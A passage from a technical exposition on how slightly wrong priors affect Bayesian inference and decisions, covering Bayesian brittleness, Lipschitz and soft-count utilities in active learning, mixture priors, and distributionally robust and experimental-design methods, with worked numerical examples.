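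Dividing by p(D) removes most of the protection against errors in the prior when the data were improbable. In the earlier example of two scans on which tumours are rare, the assumed prior splits a probability of 0.002 equally between A and B, while the true prior gives all of it to B. The priors are 0.002 apart. If a laboratory reports that exactly one of the scans shows a tumour, but not which, A and B are equally likely under the assumed prior, but B is certain under the true one. The posteriors are therefore 1 apart, 500 times the distance between the priors. The report had probability 0.002, so the halved bound is also exactly 1.

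Long sequences of data are always improbable in this sense. Any particular record of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million. Sprungk argues that inference becomes more sensitive to the prior as data accumulate, even though posteriors usually converge on the truth. Suppose one person considers every bias of a coin between 0 and 1 equally likely. Another agrees, except that they give no probability to biases between 0.4995 and 0.5005. Their priors are only 0.002 apart. After enough tosses of a fair coin, the first posterior concentrates around 0.5 and the second just outside the gap, so their ℓ1 distance approaches 2. However, their estimates of the bias differ by only about 0.0005, which matters only to someone whose decision depends on such a small difference.

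The division by p(D) also affects programs that update repeatedly and approximate each posterior before using it as the next prior. Wang and Gorodetsky show that the final error is at most a weighted sum of the errors made at each update. Later observations can multiply an early error by one over their probability. Wang and Gorodetsky also give conditions under which new data shrink the error instead, as people often observe in practice.

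### Bayesian brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, found a much more extreme sensitivity when they changed the model of the data as well as the prior. Each parameter value gives a probability distribution for the observations, and each of these distributions may move by a small total variation distance α. Their summary paper, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015), states that if the measurements are fine enough, then however small α is and however many data there are, some permitted model gives a posterior estimate at the highest possible value of the quantity of interest, and another gives one at the lowest. This holds for almost any standard model of continuous data.

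Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, show how this works with the four observations 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. They generated the data from a bell-like distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with mean θ = 0.30. With a uniform prior on θ, the ordinary posterior mean is 0.26. Cutting narrow notches at the four observed values in the distribution for every θ below 0.99 makes the data impossible unless θ is at least 0.99, so the posterior mean exceeds 0.99. The notches can be so narrow that each distribution barely changes. Under the original model with θ = 0.99, the probability of four values of 0.40 or less is about 10^−38.

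The posterior bound explains why such a small change is enough. With fine measurements, the probability of the observed values is smaller than the permitted change, so the change can remove all of it. Removing the probability around a single observed value makes the whole data set impossible, so more data do not help.

A second theorem covers priors that fix only some features of the unknown distribution, such as its first k moments (the averages of x, x² and so on). Many distributions share these moments, and the posterior estimate of the mean can again lie anywhere in its range if the measurements are fine enough. The required precision can be extreme. In one version with a single observation between 0 and 1, the published formula guarantees that the upper limit of this estimate is within 0.01 of 1 at a measurement error of about 10^−9 when k = 1, but only at about 10^−34 when k = 5. Brittleness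 may appear at larger errors than the formula guarantees, but Owhadi and colleagues note that at a fixed precision the result does not seem to persist once k is large enough.

Wallstrom and Higdon accept the mathematics but object that the harmful models depend on data already seen. Nobody would know where to put the notches before seeing the data, or believe in them afterwards. Owhadi and colleagues reply that robust Bayesian analysis always involves looking for the worst prior after seeing the data, so the objection would rule out the whole method. This reply defends the theorem as a criticism of such analyses, but it does not show that an ordinary model, chosen in advance, is likely to be wrong in this way.

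Another objection is that the harmful models make the observed data almost impossible. In reply, Owhadi and colleagues require every distribution to give the data a probability within a factor *a* of a common reference value. In their example, the highest prior estimate of a certain probability is 0.5. At *a* = 1, the highest posterior estimate is also 0.5, because all the distributions explain the data equally well and nothing can be learned. The highest posterior estimate rises to 0.8 at *a* = 2 and 0.99 at *a* = 10. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict. The example does show that data cannot settle a question if we may decide afterwards which hypotheses explain them best, but a fixed model can learn without allowing that choice.

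In *When Bayesian Inference Shatters* (2013), Owhadi and Scovel suggested that calculating robustness before seeing the data might solve the problem. They withdrew this suggestion in a later blog post, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. If a prior excludes the truth, moving a tiny amount of probability near it can make the posterior converge to the truth. The statistician Christian Hennig objected in the comments that one can avoid priors that exclude serious possibilities. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that this works when the set of parameters is bounded and includes the truth, but not when the set is unbounded or the model is wrong. They also pointed to climate models that update repeatedly, where numerical approximation may introduce the error unintentionally.

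### Why the Lipschitz theorems still hold

A posterior can be badly wrong without much loss in average-case value, because that value weights each observation by its probability. If we multiply the formula for the difference between the posteriors by p(D) and sum over all possible data, the division by p(D) disappears. For each hypothesis, the probabilities of the data sum to 1, so

Σ_D p(D) · (ℓ1 distance between the posteriors after D) ≤ 2‖p − q‖

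This is the step that kept the average gap between posteriors small in the proof for Thompson sampling.

Suppose a surgeon operates on one of the two patients after the laboratory's report, and the operation is worth 1 if that patient has the tumour. Under the assumed prior, the two patients are equally likely to have it, so the surgeon may choose A. Under the true prior, A is certainly the wrong choice, so the loss after the report is 1. The expected loss before the report is only 0.002, because the report is so rare. This equals the limit M · d for bounded payoffs.

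The same reasoning applies to the notches. We can treat each combination of a parameter and a set of n observations as one hypothesis. If each distribution moves by at most α in total variation, the distribution over these combinations moves by at most nα. For a payoff between 0 and M that depends on the parameter and the action, an exact procedure therefore loses at most 2Mnα on average. With four observations and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.008M, even though the posterior after a particular dataset may be completely wrong.

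Theorem 2 takes a minimum over hypotheses instead of an average, so an unlikely hypothesis counts as much as a likely one. A utility based on posterior beliefs can violate the theorem's condition. Suppose the utility is the posterior probability of the true labelling. If B has the tumour, this utility after the laboratory's report is 0.5 under the assumed prior and 1 under the true one. The change is 250 times the distance between the priors, and this ratio grows without limit as tumours become rarer. Yet the average-case value of any fixed policy under this utility changes by at most ‖p − q‖, because the labellings whose posterior probabilities are most sensitive to the prior are also the least likely to be true.

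An average-case guarantee suits a hospital that sets its rules before any reports arrive, but is less useful to a surgeon who already has the unusual report. The loss from the surgeon's decision is bounded by M times the distance between the posteriors. This bound can be as large as M · d/p(D), up to a maximum of M.

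## Protecting a decision against a slightly wrong prior

An exact procedure that counts hypotheses can lose all its utility when the prior is slightly wrong. To guard against this, Cuong and colleagues recommend using a Lipschitz utility and also propose mixing several priors, while researchers in robust optimisation favour choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable nearby prior.

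### A count that fades out

The ramp introduced earlier replaces the hard cut-off with a weight that grows with a hypothesis's probability until it reaches 1:

f_p(S, h) = Σ min(p(h′)/τ, 1), over all h′ that disagree with h somewhere on S

If the probability of one hypothesis changes by x, its weight changes by at most x/τ. Summing over the eliminated hypotheses shows that the utility changes by at most ‖p − p′‖/τ, so this soft count has Lipschitz constant L = 1/τ. As with version space reduction, half that constant also works, because gains and losses of probability change the sum in opposite directions.

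The soft count also has an upper limit, M = 1/τ, that doesn't depend on the size of the pool, because no weight exceeds p(h′)/τ and the probabilities sum to 1. With the sharper constants, an exact procedure loses at most 2d/τ on average and d/τ in the worst case, where d is the distance between the priors.

In the six-hypothesis example with δ = 0.001 and τ = 0.05, the two common hypotheses have weight 1 and the four rare ones have weight 0.02 each. Asking about x0 rules out one common hypothesis if the answer is 0, and everything except that hypothesis if the answer is 1. Its average-case value under the assumed prior is

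0.502 × 1 + 0.498 × 1.08 = 1.040

Asking about x1 almost always rules out only the four rare hypotheses, so its average-case value is

0.996 × 0.08 + 0.004 × 2.06 = 0.088

The worst-case values are 1 and 0.08. Every exact procedure now queries x0, which is the right choice under the true prior. The table shows the average-case results for other values of τ.

| τ | Value of x0 | Value of x1 | Distance at which an exact procedure switches to x1 |
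|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.992 | 4.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 1.199 | 0.408 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 1.040 | 0.088 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.008 | 0.56 |

At τ = 1, the ramp covers every probability, so the soft count is version space reduction. As τ approaches 0, it becomes the hard count. A larger τ tolerates a larger error in the prior but makes the utility less like a count. At most 1/τ hypotheses can have full weight, or 20 at τ = 0.05. If a million labellings are equally likely, they all lie on the ramp at that τ, and the soft count ranks queries exactly as version space reduction does.

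When only a few hypotheses are plausible, the soft count can count each of them in full and still protect the decision against a slightly wrong prior. In the example with 20 ranked scans, each of the 21 plausible labellings has a probability of about 0.048, so they all count in full at τ = 0.04. The million or so other labellings, which are possible only because we allowed for labelling errors, have a combined probability of at most 0.00002 and add at most 0.0005 to any score. An exact procedure therefore queries a scan near the middle of the ranking, whereas under the hard count it could query the scan with the largest shadow.

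### When the utility is not free to change

In active learning, a utility that rewards eliminating hypotheses is almost always a proxy for the real goal, an accurate classifier. If that proxy is fragile, people can use another. But when a utility represents what the decision maker actually wants, replacing it with a smoother one may make the procedure robust, but the procedure then solves the wrong problem.

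Suppose a technician can run one test on a machine and must then inspect by hand every fault that is still possible. Each inspection takes an hour, however unlikely the fault, so the test saves one hour for every fault it eliminates. A soft count would give the wrong number of hours saved.

But whether the decision is fragile here depends on whose probabilities decide which faults are possible. If the technician works from a list based on the assumed prior, ruling out four rare faults saves four hours, even if those faults could never have occurred. The list doesn't change with the true prior, so there is no fragility to fix. If an inspector with better information draws up the list after the test, the saving jumps as the true prior changes, as the prosecutor's success did when the judge knew the true probability of guilt. Smoothing the utility would only hide that jump, so the remedy is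 to choose an action that leaves some slack, as the lower price and the more cautious investigation did.

Smoothing also gives less weight to rare hypotheses, which may matter most. At τ = 0.05, an aggressive tumour with probability 0.001 has a fiftieth of the weight of a common harmless one. The hard count gives them equal weight, but it also gives a rare harmless tumour the same weight, because it counts every hypothesis equally regardless of how dangerous it is.

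A more direct way to protect against them is to include the stakes in the utility, weighting each eliminated hypothesis h′ by p(h′) times its seriousness. This utility is Lipschitz in the prior, with L equal to the greatest seriousness. In the six-hypothesis example at δ = 0.001, asking about x1 becomes the better choice under the assumed prior once each rare hypothesis is about 247 times as serious as a common one. The procedure then loses everything again if the rare hypotheses turn out to be impossible. This sensitivity comes from the stakes themselves, which are high enough that an error of 0.001 in a probability is large and matters under any choice of utility.

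Capping the loss does little to help. Watson and Holmes (2015) note in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* that one can always cap a loss in practice, for instance at the GDP of the United States, but a cap that high makes the bound M · d too loose to be useful.

### Mixing several priors

People who cannot settle on one prior can often list a few candidates. Cuong and colleagues had in mind classifiers with a *regularizer*, a penalty that keeps the model's coefficients small. Choosing the penalty's strength amounts to choosing a prior. People normally try several strengths and keep the one that does best on held-out labelled examples, but an active learner starts with few labels or none.

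Their solution is a *mixture prior*, a weighted average of the candidates. The algorithm repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

- It predicts the labels of each unlabelled example by averaging the candidates' predictions, using their current weights.
- It applies an ordinary criterion such as maximum Gibbs error to these averages and queries the example that scores best.
- It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability which that candidate gave to the observed label, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.
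- It updates each candidate separately by Bayes' rule.

Suppose two candidate priors have equal weight, and the probability that scan A shows a tumour is 0.4 under the first and 0.1 under the second. If the doctor finds a tumour in scan A, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2.

If the mixture is close to the true prior, the earlier theorems apply. But if the true prior is one of J equally weighted candidates, its distance from the mixture can be as large as 2(1 − 1/J), or 1.5 for four candidates. Theorem 5 covers this case for the minimum-cost problem, in which the program must identify the true labelling with as few queries as possible. If r(p1) is the procedure's approximation factor under the mixture p1, then

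c_p0(A(p1)) ≤ J · r(p1) · min_π c_p1(π)

A policy's average cost under the mixture is the mean of its average costs under the J candidates. Since costs are never negative, its average cost under any one candidate is at most J times that mean. With 1,000 ranked scans, for example, binary search needs at most ten queries whatever the prior. An exact procedure that uses a mixture of four candidates therefore averages at most ten queries under the mixture, and at most 40 under the true candidate.

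This bound compares the procedure with the best policy for the mixture. The theorem also compares it with the best policy for the true prior:

c_p0(A(p1)) ≤ r(p1) · ((J − 1)/min_h p0(h) + 1) · min_π c_p0(π)

Here the factor grows as the smallest true probability shrinks. With four candidates, an exact procedure and 21 equally likely labellings, the factor is 64. If one labelling instead has a true probability of one in a million, the factor is about three million.

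This second bound is too weak to be useful. With m hypotheses, the smallest probability is at most 1/m, so the factor is at least m + 1 for any real mixture. But a policy that rules out at least one hypothesis with each query finishes within m − 1 queries, and the best policy needs at least one, so the first policy never uses more than m − 1 times as many queries as the best one, whichever prior it used.

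Theorem 5 has no counterpart for maximising a value, because a policy can have a high average value across the candidates and still earn nothing under one of them. Suppose a coin is certain to land heads under one candidate and certain to land tails under another. The two bets are equally good under the mixture, so an exact procedure may pick the one that is sure to lose under the true candidate.

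Mixing priors doesn't fix the counting utility either. If we mix the true and assumed priors of the six-hypothesis example in equal parts, each rare hypothesis still has positive probability, δ/2, so all six count and every exact procedure still queries x1. At μ = 0, the utility counts every hypothesis that has positive probability under any prior in the mixture, so adding another prior can add hypotheses to the count but never remove them.

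*Thompson Sampling with a Mixture Prior* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2021) applies mixtures to bandit problems. It bounds the expected regret over n rounds by a term for learning the rewards once the right component is known, plus a term for identifying that component among J, which grows like √(Jn) apart from logarithmic factors. With four components and 10,000 rounds, √(Jn) is 200, or 0.02 per round. The bound assumes that problems are drawn from the mixture. Because regret is never negative, the averaging argument behind Theorem 5 extends the bound to any single component, but makes it J times larger if the components are equally likely.

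### What the 2016 experiments measured

Cuong and colleagues tested the mixture on logistic regression with four regularizer strengths, each corresponding to a Gaussian prior on the coefficients. The variances of these priors ranged from 0.1 to 100. The program started with ten randomly chosen labelled examples and selected the rest by maximum Gibbs error. The score was the area under the accuracy curve for the first 150 selected examples, averaged over 100 runs with different starting examples.

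| Prior | 20 Newsgroups (seven text tasks) | UCI (seven other data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single prior | 83.37 | 77.05 |
| Mixture of the four | 82.71 | 76.59 |
| Mean of the four single priors | 79.60 | 75.21 |
| Worst single prior | 73.48 | 72.72 |
| Mixture, examples chosen at random | 78.86 | 74.06 |

On the text tasks, the mixture scored 0.66 points below the best single prior and more than nine points above the worst. Picking one of the four priors at random would have scored about three points below the mixture on average. Active learning with the worst prior did worse than labelling random examples with the mixture, so the loss from a bad prior was larger than the gain from active learning.

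These results support the mixture as a hedge among quite different priors, but they do not test the fragility theorem. Maximum Gibbs error aims to maximize version space reduction, which is Lipschitz in the prior, and no experiment used a counting utility. The closest test of a small change in the prior compared two similar regularizers, which gave similar scores, as expected from Theorem 1. The scores also measured the final classifier's accuracy, which none of the theorems cover.

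### Choosing for the least favourable prior nearby

Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 that a decision maker without a trustworthy model should choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Watson and Holmes object that this rule is extremely pessimistic, because it ignores evidence about which outcomes are likely. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *maxmin expected utility* (1989) is less pessimistic. The decision maker has a set of priors, scores each action by its lowest expected utility over that set, and chooses the action with the highest score. If the set contains a single prior, this is ordinary expected utility.

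Engineers and statisticians call the same idea *distributionally robust optimisation* and usually define the set as all distributions within some radius ρ of the assumed one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

If the true prior lies in the neighbourhood, the chosen policy earns at least its score. This guarantee needs no Lipschitz condition, so it also holds for the counting utility. But the score can be far below what a better-informed chooser would get. If the utility is Lipschitz and the value of every policy changes by at most C per unit of distance, the maximin choice loses at most 2Cρ. An exact procedure that uses a single prior within ρ of the truth has the same bound, so the maximin method is most useful where the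 Lipschitz condition fails.

In the six-hypothesis example with the hard count and δ = 0.001, the true prior is 0.008 away from the assumed one. Removing all the probability from one rare hypothesis moves the prior by 0.002, so a neighbourhood of radius 0.004 includes priors that give two rare hypotheses zero probability. The table shows the lowest value of each query over the neighbourhood.

| Radius ρ | x0, average | x1, average | x0, worst | x1, worst |
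|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.002 | 2.99 | 4.00 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.002 to 0.004 | 2.49 | 3.00 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.004 to 0.006 | Just below 2 | Just above 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.006 to 0.008 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.008 to 0.996 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For worst-case value, maximin is sure to choose x0 only when the neighbourhood contains the true prior. For average-case value, it switches to x0 slightly earlier, at a radius of 0.006, when the neighbourhood includes priors with a single rare hypothesis left. With any smaller radius, it makes the same mistake as the exact procedure and loses everything.

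If the assumed prior was right, choosing x0 for this protection lowers the average utility from 4.00 to 2.99. At a radius of 0.996 or more, the neighbourhood includes priors that rule out (1, 0) as well. Neither query then guarantees anything, so maximin gives no reason to prefer x0.

The shape of the neighbourhood matters as much as its size. Many methods admit every prior q whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the assumed prior, D(q‖p1), is at most ρ. This set includes the example's true prior once ρ reaches 0.004 (using natural logarithms). If a method limits the reverse divergence, D(p1‖q), instead, every prior in the set must give positive probability to all six hypotheses. The true prior does not, so it is never included, and maximin chooses x1 however large ρ is.

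The usual direction has the opposite weakness. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) points out that every distribution in such a set gives zero probability to whatever the central distribution rules out. In the earlier example, where the assumed prior gives the new treatment no chance of working, the planner would not try it however large the radius.

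### The Lipschitz constant as a price

For losses that are Lipschitz in the state, the worst case over a Wasserstein neighbourhood has a simple form. If an action's loss changes by at most K per unit of distance between states, then, as Kuhn and colleagues show,

highest expected loss within ρ ≤ expected loss under the assumed prior + K · ρ

This is the earlier duality bound, with ρ in place of W1. The two sides are equal if the loss is convex and the state can take any value, in which case the worst-case expected loss rises by exactly K for each unit of ρ.

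Suppose two stocking plans have convex losses. The lean plan has an expected loss of 3 and K = 10, and the generous plan has an expected loss of 4 and K = 2. At a radius of ρ, their scores are 3 + 10ρ and 4 + 2ρ, so the lean plan is better when ρ is below 1/8 and the generous plan is better when ρ is above it.

If every action has the same K, the extra term cancels out. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that this happens in the newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders stock before it knows the demand and loses a fixed amount for each unit too many or too few. The robust order is then the same as the ordinary one for any radius. The extra calculation adds no protection, but little was needed, because such losses were already strongly stable in Kadane and Chuang's sense.

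When the loss jumps, as it does for sending a lorry over the bridge, K is infinite and the formula is useless. The maximin choice still exists, but one has to find it another way.

With a Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood, the increase in worst-case expected loss depends on the loss's variability rather than its steepness. For a loss that is linear in a Gaussian unknown, a neighbourhood of radius ρ adds √(2ρ) standard deviations of the loss, so a radius of 0.005 adds a tenth of a standard deviation.

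### Robust choice of experiments

*Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) applies maximin to the prior in experimental design. In its example, a doctor can order one of two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the disease, but it gives half of healthy patients a false positive. Test B is wrong 18.4% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. If the prior probability of disease is 50%, both tests have an expected information gain of about 0.216 nats.

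If the true probability could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, test A's gain ranges from 0.207 to 0.221, while test B's never falls below 0.214, so B is the maximin choice. The difference is tiny, as expected, because information gain is continuous in the prior when there are two hypotheses and two results.

Finding the lowest information gain over a neighbourhood is hard in general, so Go and Isaac replace the gain with a straight-line approximation at the assumed prior. The resulting score is too high by at most ρ, and the samples used to estimate the ordinary gain are enough to compute it.

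Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, allow the likelihood to be wrong as well as the prior. They set up a game in which the experimenter chooses a design and an imaginary opponent then changes the joint distribution of the unknown and the data, within a Kullback–Leibler budget. The experimenter's guaranteed gain turns out to be a known quantity, *Sibson's α-mutual information*, minus a term that is the same for every design. The number α, which here has nothing to do with approximation, lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the opponent's budget grows. Near α = 1, the robust score is roughly

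expected information gain − (1 − α)/2 × variance of the information gain

so it penalizes designs whose results are sometimes very informative and sometimes not. The game also changes how the experimenter should learn from the data. The best update raises the likelihood to the power α before applying Bayes' rule, which gives the data less influence.

The method was tested in 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems. In a linear regression, the model assumed Gaussian noise but the real noise had heavier tails. In a trial comparing two versions of a product, the real counts varied more than the model allowed. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the final estimates.

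| α | Regression, random design | Regression, best design | Trial, random design | Trial, best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.253 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

With the best designs, the robust method reduced the error by about 4% in the regression and by up to a third in the trial. Part of the improvement came from the cautious update, since the error also fell with random designs. In the trial, setting α too small made the estimates worse again. In a larger version with 100 subjects, the ordinary method gave version A to 41 of them, while the robust method at α = 0.147 gave it to nobody. The typical error still fell from 0.106 to 0.071. A rival robust method that gave version A to 39 subjects did nearly as well, with an error of 0.076.

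These experiments test a wrong model of the data, not a wrong prior, because in the trial the simulation drew the true success rates from the same prior that the experimenter assumed. They also compare several values of α after the fact. Abdulsamad and colleagues say that their designs may be too conservative and that setting α as data come in is still an open problem.

### How wide to make the neighbourhood

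Watson and Holmes likewise consider the choice of radius for Kullback–Leibler neighbourhoods an open problem. Dellaporta and colleagues explain that a neighbourhood that is too small leaves out the true distribution and gives overconfident decisions, while one large enough to include it may also include many implausible distributions and give overly cautious decisions.

They illustrate this with data containing 20% outliers. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fitted models was 0.42 for the true distribution but only 0.17 for a distribution with its mean in the wrong place, so any neighbourhood wide enough to include the true distribution also included the wrong one. They then fitted the model with a method that resists outliers and measured distance by maximum mean discrepancy. The true distribution was then 0.55 away and the wrong one 0.65, so a neighbourhood could include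 the true distribution and exclude the wrong one.

One can also use the data to determine the width. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) builds the set of distributions from the decision maker's uncertainty about the model's parameters and their aversion to it. The set shrinks as the posterior concentrates. But a posterior can also concentrate on a wrong model, so the paper adds a separate Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood for this case, and one still has to choose its radius.

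Choosing τ for a soft count requires a similar judgement. For worst-case value in the six-hypothesis example, the soft count leads to the right query as long as τ is more than half the distance between the priors, while maximin needs a radius at least as large as that distance. Overestimating the error does less harm with the soft count, because a large τ only turns it into version space reduction, which is still a sensible way to choose queries. With maximin, too wide a neighbourhood can make the queries indistinguishable. Softening the count is therefore the safer remedy if the count was only a stand-in, but maximin at least leaves the count intact if that is what the decision maker wants.
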